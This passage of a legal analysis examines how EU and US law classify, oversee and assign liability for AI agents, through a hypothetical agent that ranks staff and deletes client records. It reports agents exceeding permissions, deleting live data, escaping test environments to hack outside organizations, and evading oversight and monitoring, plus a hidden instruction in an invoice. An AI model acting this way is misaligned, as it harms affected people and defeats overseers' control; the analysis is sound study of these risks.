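- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work. The ranking did this. Giving the ranking to a separate sub-agent would not have helped the builder, because the Commission would assess agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as one system. The classification would also be the same if the manager had approved every license withdrawal, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

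A provider that relies on an exception must record its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. The Council of the EU (2026) kept both duties in the July amendment but simplified the registration. A provider that never expected its product to evaluate anyone would have no reason to do either.

### High-risk from the start, later or never

Providers must classify their own systems before the first sale. The Commission's draft bases the classification on the system's intended purpose at that time, so an agent's classification depends on how the provider presented it, not on what it did later.

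If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing encourages them. The table applies this rule to three ways of selling the same agent.

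| How the builder presents the agent | Is evaluating employees part of its purpose? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| It can do any office task, and the materials exclude nothing | Yes, because the materials set no limits | High-risk from the first sale |
| The terms exclude high-risk uses, but a sales video shows the agent ranking staff by activity | Yes, because the video promotes the use | High-risk from the first sale |
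| It finds duplicate subscriptions and unused storage, and all the materials rule out assessing staff | No | Not high-risk, even after the ranking |

Real marketing may fall between the second and third rows. Suppose the builder advertises that the agent "takes back licenses from inactive users." The builder could argue that it intended the agent only to judge whether a license was still needed, for example by withdrawing one that nobody had opened for ninety days, and not to judge people by ranking their output. A regulator could reply that finding inactive users requires data on what each person does, and that the agent could easily go on to rank people with that data.

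The third row shows a weakness in the draft. The Commission requires any limits on use to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials, but this passage does not require the builder to stop the agent from crossing them. A builder could in good faith exclude staff evaluation from the agent's intended uses but leave it with full access to employees' activity records, and the system could still fall outside the high-risk category even if the agent ranked the employees.

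National regulators can review a provider's classification, order corrections and impose fines if the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In the first two cases, a regulator that learned of the ranking would find that the agent had been high-risk all along. The ranking would help prove that the use was feasible and foreseeable, but would not itself change the agent's status.

### A change of purpose that nobody made

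Under Article 25(1) of the Act, a system can become high-risk after its sale. If a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk, that party becomes its provider. If the manager had told the agent to find the thirty least productive employees and take away their licenses, the firm would have turned a savings tool into a tool for evaluating staff and taken on the provider's duties.

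The manager gave the agent only a target and a deadline. Article 25 applies to a person or organization that changes a system's purpose, and an agent is neither. The firm could say it used the product as sold. The employees could answer that a deployer uses a system under its own authority, so whatever the agent does under that authority is the firm's use. That is a good argument for holding the firm responsible for the use, but Article 25 requires a change of purpose, and it is hard to see how an organization could change a purpose without knowing it.

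Whether the firm had adopted the new use would probably depend on what it knew. If the manager opened the log on Wednesday, saw the ranking and let the agent continue, the firm would arguably have adopted it. Running the agent again the next month with the same method would strengthen that case. The Commission's draft similarly counts an employer's omissions, as well as its acts, as decisions about workers, although the Commission did not write that passage for Article 25. The drawback of a rule that depends on knowledge is that it favors a firm that never reads the log.

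The Act also defines a *substantial modification* as a change after the sale, made by anyone, that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues consider when an agent's drift in behavior during use becomes such a modification, and conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

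This does not help with the firm's agent if it started as an ordinary savings tool, because Article 25 attaches consequences to a substantial modification only if the system was already high-risk. It is also doubtful that a subgoal lasting a few days changes the system at all when the model, code and permissions stayed the same. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could address such cases.

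If the firm did become the provider, the builder would stop being the provider of that particular system. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to give its successor technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

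Under the draft guidelines, one sentence in the builder's terms would therefore not keep a broadly marketed agent out of the high-risk category, but under Article 25 the same sentence could release the builder from helping a customer that had become the provider. That customer would then owe a provider's duties for software that it did not write and might have no right to inspect.

### Whether a fixed purpose can describe an agent

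Legal scholars disagree about whether agents can be classified by intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues work within the Act's categories. Their article builds on *Ahead of the Curve* (Oueslati and Staes-Polet, June 2025), a report from The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit where two of the article's three authors work. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that high-risk status triggers the Act's most demanding requirements, and that an agent's adaptability makes its use hard to determine in advance. They leave open whether a provider could keep an agent out of the high-risk category just by describing its purpose narrowly, or whether regulators could look at how customers actually use it.

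They credit the Commission's draft with "much-needed clarity" because it makes a general-purpose agent high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its materials. This rule settles how to classify agents with careless or evasive descriptions, but not carefully described ones, because the Commission still starts from the provider's materials and does not treat actual use as sufficient to reclassify a system.

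In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego reject classifying agents by their intended purpose. They argue that a static purpose cannot describe software that chooses its intermediate steps as it runs, because those steps are "inherently unforeseeable" to the developer.

An experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues gives this view some support. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for profit. A later version with better models and oversight tools ran at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, a purchase that no provider would have listed in its technical documentation.

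To classify an agent, a provider has to predict whether it is likely to be used in one of the listed areas, which is often much easier than predicting its every step. A provider that gives an agent access to staff accounts and activity records, and sells it as a way to cut license costs, can foresee that the agent may start comparing the people who hold the licenses. Osmond and Jego's own view that a developer's choices strictly limit an agent's behavior supports this, because an agent cannot evaluate employees whose data it cannot reach.

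To make such predictions, Nannini and colleagues, who wrote before the Commission published its draft, recommend that a provider list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. In their classification, an agent that screens job applications is high-risk. One that answers customers and issues refunds mainly faces transparency and data protection rules, unless someone connects it to credit or insurance decisions. For the cost-cutting agent, the list would have included staff accounts and the employees themselves. The legal test would still be the provider's intention, but the builder would have learned which uses to exclude and, more usefully, which permissions to remove.

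One EU rule already depends less on intention. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make this "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

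A similar test for high-risk uses would suit agents better than the current one. A regulator could give the cost-cutting agent the same task many times, count how often it ranked employees and check whether anything stopped it, and the builder's brochure would matter much less. This test would take more work to apply, and it would probably make more systems high-risk, including some whose agents never evaluated anyone in practice. It would also do less to cover deployers, because the ban applies to a deployer only if it uses the system to make the forbidden material. A firm whose agent ranked its staff unasked would not meet an equivalent condition for high-risk uses.

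### When the high-risk rules apply

If the agent had ranked the employees in 2026, no one would have had high-risk duties under the Act on any of these answers, because those rules do not apply yet. EU data protection law would still have applied to the use of the employees' data.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating employees | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
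| Products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

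The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cutoff date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Setting a new subgoal does not change an agent's design, but replacing its model might. Builders often replace models, so an agent sold before the cutoff could lose its exemption through a routine upgrade.

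## Which party owes the oversight duties

Suppose the EU's high-risk rules were already in force, and the firm's cost-cutting agent had been high-risk from its first sale because the builder's video showed it ranking staff. The AI Act would then require people to oversee the agent and would divide that work among the companies that build and use it. Each company sees a different part of what the agent does, so a company may owe a duty without having the information to perform it.

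| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | What it can see of the agent's subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (provider of the model) | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess risks and report serious incidents | Habits that appear in its own tests, and perhaps text passing through its servers |
| Agent builder (provider of the system) | Manage risks, design the agent so that people can oversee it, write instructions, make it keep logs | Behavior in its own tests, then whatever the product or its customers report back |
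| The firm (deployer) | Assign a competent person, follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep logs, inform workers | The plan and the log, if someone opens them |
| Private user | None as a deployer | The plan and the log, usually with less knowledge to interpret them |

### The provider of the model

The model developer's duties do not depend on what the firm does with the agent. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

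Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's high capabilities. These providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers about the Act, includes escape from human control among the possible systemic risks.

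A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how providers can meet these duties. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the code's commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if those risks are acceptable.

None of this would have prevented the ranking of employees, because thirty withdrawn licenses fall far short of a systemic risk. The duty to inform the agent builder is more relevant. If tests had shown that the model tends to finish a task almost regardless of the consequences, the developer should have told the builder.

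The developer may also hold the fullest record of the agent's subgoals. If the builder reaches the model over the internet, every plan the agent writes passes through the developer's servers. But the plans might not show that an old storage volume held a client's records, and contracts may limit what the developer's staff can read. If the builder runs a downloaded copy, the developer sees none of the plans.

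### The provider of the agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini and colleagues, treats an agent built on another company's model as a model and a system that are regulated separately. The developer is responsible for the model and the builder for the system. The builder has to obtain the developer's documentation and account for the model's known limitations when managing the agent's risks. Training the model further rarely makes the builder a model provider too. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, that happens only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

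Article 14 requires the builder to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and avoid trusting its output automatically. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

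The builder can put oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the builder could make an agent pause whenever it starts to process data about employees, or write in the manual that the deployer should check for such processing. In both cases the builder has to anticipate the problem without knowing what the deployer's manager will ask for or what data the deployer stores.

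Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may teach a system to evade oversight when oversight gets in the way of the result. A builder that only buys access to a model did not run that training and has limited means of finding out whether it had this effect.

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into concrete requirements. The Future Society, as quoted by Nannini and colleagues, concluded that the standards then in development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents." Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful because the draft standard on oversight covers autonomous systems that work in several steps. However, the draft's detailed text was still confidential in April 2026.

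### The deployer

Article 26 would require the firm to follow the builder's instructions, monitor the agent and keep the logs under the firm's control for at least six months. The firm must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the firm has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the builder and the authorities.

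The firm can perform most of these duties because only it has both the agent's log and knowledge of what its storage contains. The manager could have opened the log on Wednesday, recognized the client's volume and stopped the deletion. An operations manager told only to reach a savings target may not have been the right person to oversee the agent, and that would be the firm's own failing.

The firm would also have found it nearly impossible to meet an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them at work. It could not tell them about a ranking that the agent had not yet planned and the manager never saw. It could have warned them only if the builder had foreseen that the agent might evaluate staff and said so in the instructions.

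*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a general problem in the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own plans but may never hear about those limitations. Some risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when parts from different companies work together. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who hold that it is coherent to hold a party accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time.

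### The private user

The Act does not treat private users as deployers. Suppose a woman buys the same agent to cut her household's bills, and it cancels her father's emergency alarm service as unnecessary because he has not pressed the button for fourteen months. Neither she nor anyone else owes duties under Article 26.

The builder and the model developer keep their own duties, but neither is present to read the agent's log. The exception for private use reasonably spares households from running a compliance program. However, it leaves private customers relying entirely on what the builder put into the product, because the Act does not require them to follow instructions to supervise the agent.

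The harm may also fall on a stranger. If the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer belonged to a hobbyist, the hobbyist would not be a deployer, but someone running the same agent for a small online shop and making the same mistake would be.

### Why approving each step does not scale

Suppose the firm's agent took 1,500 steps during the week, such as opening an account page or reading an invoice, and the manager had to approve each one. At one minute per step, that would take 25 hours for a single agent, and the manager would probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Reed and colleagues see the same risk of rubber-stamping even where AI only recommends actions and a person makes the final decision.

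More careful reading would not necessarily help, because individual steps may not reveal the subgoal they serve. Counting the documents an employee wrote looks like routine research, and the manager expects an agent assigned to save money to withdraw licenses. Only someone who connected the two steps would notice that the agent was now judging employees by their output.

Companies therefore use software to search agents' records for signs of trouble. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that finding a problem afterward in one record is very different from raising an alarm across millions. Suppose a monitoring program reads a million records, ten of which contain a serious problem. If it catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the other records, staff receive about 10,000 alerts, and only about one in 1,100 is real.

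A second agent can supervise the first. In the vending machine experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Anthropic later added an AI "CEO" above the agent that ran the shop, and results in its own offices improved substantially. Anthropic also improved the underlying models at the same time, so it is unclear how much the supervisor contributed. The shop at the *Wall Street Journal* still lost money.

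Oversight seems more workable if a person has to approve only a few kinds of event. An agent could stop for approval when it adopts an aim that the user never mentioned, when it begins to use a new type of personal data, or before it does something irreversible. In the firm's case, that would have meant perhaps three questions in a week. The agent should not decide when a question is due, since it may skip one to finish the task.

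For this reason, Nannini and colleagues propose enforcing the limits on an agent's permissions outside the model. The software around the model would block a forbidden action, whatever justification the model generated. An agent that sorts email, for example, needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

They also suggest sorting an agent's possible actions in advance by field of work, business process and type of decision. When the agent proposes an action, the software would look up the risks of that type of action, combine them with current information such as who is affected, and determine whether a person must approve it. Deleting an empty test volume might need no approval, while deleting one with client files would. The scheme is weakest for actions that nobody thought to classify, and the safest default would be to require approval for them.

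### Agents assembled from several suppliers' parts

The firm bought a finished product, so it was clear who had to design the oversight. If its IT department had instead built the agent from one company's model, a free program that runs the model in a loop, and another company's storage management tool, the firm would have been both provider and deployer, even if it were the agent's only user. It would then have owed the design duties for parts it did not write.

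Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This requirement does not cover free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the firm could not use it to demand anything from the people who wrote the program that runs the loop.

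Written agreements also assume that people choose the suppliers. If the main agent hires another company's storage sub-agent, nobody at the firm has negotiated with that company. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, points out that shared protocols now let agents from different providers coordinate at scale. The sub-agent's provider could say it sold a storage tool and never knew about the firm, and the main agent's builder could say it never chose that sub-agent. A regulator would probably hold the builder responsible, because it decided that its product could hire other agents, but no rule in the Act settles the question.

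Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The regulated user, here the firm, would remain primarily responsible. This matches how agents come about, but a regulator would have to reconstruct each party's role afterward from records that may be spread across four companies. The Act's fixed roles are cruder but easier to apply. Britain's financial regulator faces the same problem in a system that makes named managers personally responsible. Its 2026 Mills Review, quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that the regulator may be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" when AI makes the decisions.

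### Duties on the developer whatever the purpose

California and New York avoid much of this difficulty by regulating only the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires reports within 72 hours.

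Under both laws, the duties apply regardless of the model's intended purpose or who uses it, so a developer cannot avoid them by describing its product narrowly. They fall on the party that trained the model and can test it. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it gets around oversight. Pistillo contrasts this with the AI Act, which does not expressly mention internal use.

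This simplicity comes with a very high threshold. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. In the example, these laws would give nothing to the firm, the client or the agent builder. The laws resemble the EU's duties for models with systemic risk and have no counterpart to Articles 14 and 26.

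Colorado focuses instead on the person affected. Its 2024 act required deployers to offer an appeal against harmful decisions about matters such as jobs or loans, with human review where technically feasible. The 2026 law that replaces it from January 2027 also provides for human review. If the agent had rejected job applicants based on a productivity ranking, those applicants could ask for a person to review the decision.

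This right has an advantage over supervision during use, because the reviewer can examine one outcome and the reasons for it without having followed the agent's steps. But it helps only people who know that a decision was made about them, and only if someone can undo the decision. The firm's employees did not know about the ranking, and Colorado's law would probably not cover the withdrawn licenses or the deleted records in any case. EU data protection law has a similar right to human intervention, but only for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

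### The test incidents of 2026

The firm's case is hard because the knowledge is scattered. In incidents in the summer of 2026, one company held nearly all of it. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Each company had trained the model, built the agent and set the task. Küsters writes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the behavior, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage.

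In August the Commission responded by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). This was its first use of the enforcement powers it had gained that month. The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to leading developers concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

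The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. But the Commission's powers over these incidents may depend on how far Article 2(8) of the AI Act reaches. That article exempts research, testing and development until a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute.

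Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and adds that the Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

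Scannell's reading fits the law's wording better. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose. A company supplies nothing when its agent breaks out. The official's argument gets its strength from the law's purpose, since the damage to a hacked platform is the same whether or not the model was for sale.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay inside one. The conditions for real-world tests, in Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, apply only to high-risk systems, and hacking tests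 do not fit that category easily. Even if a regulator treated an escape as a real-world test, it would still have to find a duty that the company had broken.

The Commission could instead argue that the exemption had already ended. Pistillo, who works at the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that the Act applies once a company puts a system to its own use in the EU, even if it never releases the system. A model built into such a system would count as being on the market. On this reading, the testing exemption would not cover a model that a company's European staff already used for their daily work, but it would still cover one that nobody had used outside tests. Pistillo calls the question open.

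A separate exemption covers models developed solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions. A general-purpose model that a company intends to sell would be unlikely to qualify.

The answer may depend more on the facts than on legal theory. Küsters assumes that the OpenAI model was unreleased and concludes that the incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of it, and Article 55 would have applied at least to Sol.

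Incident reporting shows how much the companies decide for themselves. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The article notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

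Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release, through the code of practice, guidance or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation as a longer-term model, since independent investigators there examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. This model would suit agents because developers run their most demanding tests before release, and harmful subgoals may first appear in those tests.

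Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a case would concern what the companies did before the tests began, so the Commission would not have to show that an escape amounts to a release. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to a model in testing.

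## Civil liability for steps no person chose

The client whose records the firm's cost-cutting agent deleted has to sue for compensation, because investigations and fines would not provide it. No person at the firm, the agent builder or the model developer chose the deletion. Suppose nobody kept a backup and the client spends $80,000 rebuilding the records. Who owes the client that money depends on the kind of claim, and for most claims it does not matter whether the agent meets a legal definition of AI.

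| Route | Who might pay for the deleted records | Does a definition of AI matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The firm | No |
| Negligence | The firm, and less often the agent builder or the model developer | Only in California, where a statute bars one defense |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | The firm | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nobody, because its liability rule concerns discrimination | No, it uses its own term |
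| EU product liability | Nobody, because the client is a business | No, software of any kind counts |
| AI LEAD Act, if Congress passed it | The agent builder or the model developer, if the act lets a business sue | Yes |

### Contract

The client's simplest claim is against the firm. If the firm promised to keep the records, it broke that promise, as the warehouse did when the vaccine room warmed up. Under US contract law the client normally does not have to show carelessness, so it hardly matters how the agent came to delete the records. But if the contract caps damages at one year's fees of $20,000, the client bears the other $60,000 of its loss.

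The firm would then want its own suppliers to pay. The agent builder's standard terms probably limit its liability, as software contracts usually do. The storage company would answer that it had carried out an instruction from the firm's own account, and the firm could reply only that no person there gave it.

American lawmakers dealt with an early form of this problem in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without a person's review. The definition does not mention intelligence or objectives, so it fits a stock-ordering program from 1999 as well as an agent that sets its own subgoals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot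 to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents could qualify as electronic agents.

The drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool and reason that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own. They had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions, but they thought programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. They left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

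The act allows contracts between machines but leaves other law to decide whose act a record is. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar gap. Baker McKenzie points out that it protects a contract formed by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Attribution is easy to establish for a program that orders parts when stock runs low, and harder when an agent agrees to something its user would have refused. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to sharing the user's data for advertising, because it had concluded that this was necessary.

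The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) covers such unexpected actions in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. It takes effect only in countries that enact it. The model law applies to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without a person's review or intervention (UNCITRAL, 2025). The system may be non-deterministic, as most agents are, meaning the same request can lead to different actions.

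Article 7 of the model law attributes a system's action according to the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The firm might argue that it used the agent to save money, not to delete records, but an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. Under Article 8, however, the other party to the contract cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

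Suppose the agent accepted a three-year storage contract because the monthly price was lower. Under Article 8, the firm would be bound unless the storage company had reason to know that the firm did not expect this. The dishonest supplier who hid a renewal instruction in its invoice did know, so it could not enforce the renewal. The supplier's case was hard to resolve under definitions that depend on who set an objective. Article 8 avoids that question because the result depends on what the two companies expected and knew.

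Courts have found it harder to work out what anyone knew when programs deal with each other. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To assess a defense of mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew, because that kind of program does only what its programmer put into it. According to TinyFish, the court limited its reasoning to such programs. Nobody who built the firm's agent had thought about the firm's storage, so looking at what its programmers knew would reveal nothing relevant.

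Under UNCITRAL's rules, the firm would have little chance of shifting the loss from the deletion to the storage company. The instruction to delete the volume would count as the firm's unless the storage company should have known that something was wrong, which is unlikely because customers delete old volumes every day. Article 10 adds that using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that companies can use to settle such matters by contract, but the European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, had not yet approved the May draft.

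### Limits on what an agent may agree to

Another way to handle surprises is to restrict an agent's authority and make the restriction visible. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose EU rules of this kind in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, and the rules could be optional for the parties. By default, whatever an agent agrees to would bind the company that deploys it, unless the counterparty acted in bad faith or the agent plainly exceeded its authority.

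Hacker and Holweg also propose a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include selling core assets, restructuring the company and making commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. German law already sets a similar limit for people, since a company's general commercial representative has no power to sell its land.

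For everything else, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" for authority. A company would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent and publish it as a color for people and as machine-readable data for other agents. An agreement that exceeded the agent's authority would be void if the other side knew or should have known about the limit, but a limit the company kept to itself would not affect outsiders. Hacker and Holweg want structured data because ordinary chat text is unreliable evidence of authority when people try to manipulate the software, as when users got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to an absurd offer.

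Hacker and Holweg's own example of the traffic light is less convincing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had tried to present the chatbot as a separate agent, but the tribunal treated it as part of the website. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the airline could have labeled the chatbot as authorized to give information and sell ordinary tickets but not to grant rebates. However, the tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone wrong information. The customer could probably still have won, because the label would have authorized the chatbot to give information.

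The proposals are also about agreements, and deleting a volume is not an agreement. They would help the client only if storage companies used the same labels for technical commands. If the firm's account had been labeled to show that its agent was not allowed to delete data, the storage company would have had to refuse the command or explain why it did not refuse.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

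If the client cannot recover enough under its contract with the firm, it may sue for negligence, including against companies it has no contract with. The client would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss.

The firm gave an agent permission to delete storage, kept no backup and did not read the log. The agent builder may have sold a product that deleted data without asking anyone. The model developer's fault is harder to show, unless it knew its model tended to finish tasks regardless of the consequences and did not tell the builder. The client would also face an obstacle in suing the builder or the developer for negligence, because many US courts do not allow such claims for purely financial loss between parties without a contract or other special relationship. Courts have not settled whether lost data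 count as damaged property.

All three companies might also be tempted to argue that the agent acted on its own. Under traditional tort law, an independent event that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm can end the defendant's responsibility. The firm might have avoided liability on that ground if a burglar had broken in and wiped the disk, and a company could argue that an agent's own decision is the same kind of event.

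California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a legislative staff analysis, no court had tested this defense, so the law is largely preemptive. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had attempted it.

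AB 316 removes a defense but does not itself make anyone liable. Legislative staff give the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it handles construction zones. A car misreads an unmarked road closure, speeds up and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win by proving that the testing or design was careless, and the company cannot avoid liability by attributing the acceleration to the AI. If the company had tested properly and could not reasonably have prevented the accident, the negligence claim would fail with or without AB 316.

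TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability (liability without fault) by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The legislature addressed much of this objection by adding a clause that keeps every other defense, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

"The agent acted autonomously" and "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do" are nearly the same argument. The staff analysis describes the bill as intended to bar the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the statute expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. The statute's text will probably prevail over the analysis, so the firm could argue that it had no reason to expect the deletion, as long as it does not present the agent's autonomy as an excuse in itself.

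That argument would be weaker now than a few years ago. In negligence law, the defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact steps that led to it. Agents with broad permissions have already deleted important data. Replit's agent did so in 2025, and in April 2026 an agent erased the live data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for rental companies. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that PocketOS needed more than three days to restore a three-month-old backup. According to TechRound, rental customers arrived for vehicles that staff could not match to a booking, and Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it in about 30 minutes.

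When asked to explain the deletion, the PocketOS agent produced text stating that it had guessed instead of checking. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, even when it reads like a confession. The agent's credentials are better evidence of fault, because someone issued them and they authorized the deletion.

AB 316 uses California's general definition of AI, which includes the words "explicit or implicit objectives". To keep the autonomy defense, a defendant would have to show that its system falls outside that definition, and so argue both that its software is not AI and that the software acted on its own. This position would have been easier to defend if the definition had specified human-defined objectives, because the defendant could have supported both claims by arguing that the agent chose its own aim. Even if a court accepted the argument,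 the defendant would only be back under the ordinary rules of negligence, where the autonomy defense remains untested.

### Colorado's rule on intended use

Colorado limits a developer's liability by a different test, based on how the developer intended its technology to be used. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the state's 2026 law on automated decision-making gives individuals no new right to sue. It determines how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under existing law. The law does not cover the deletion of the records, but it could cover the ranking of employees.

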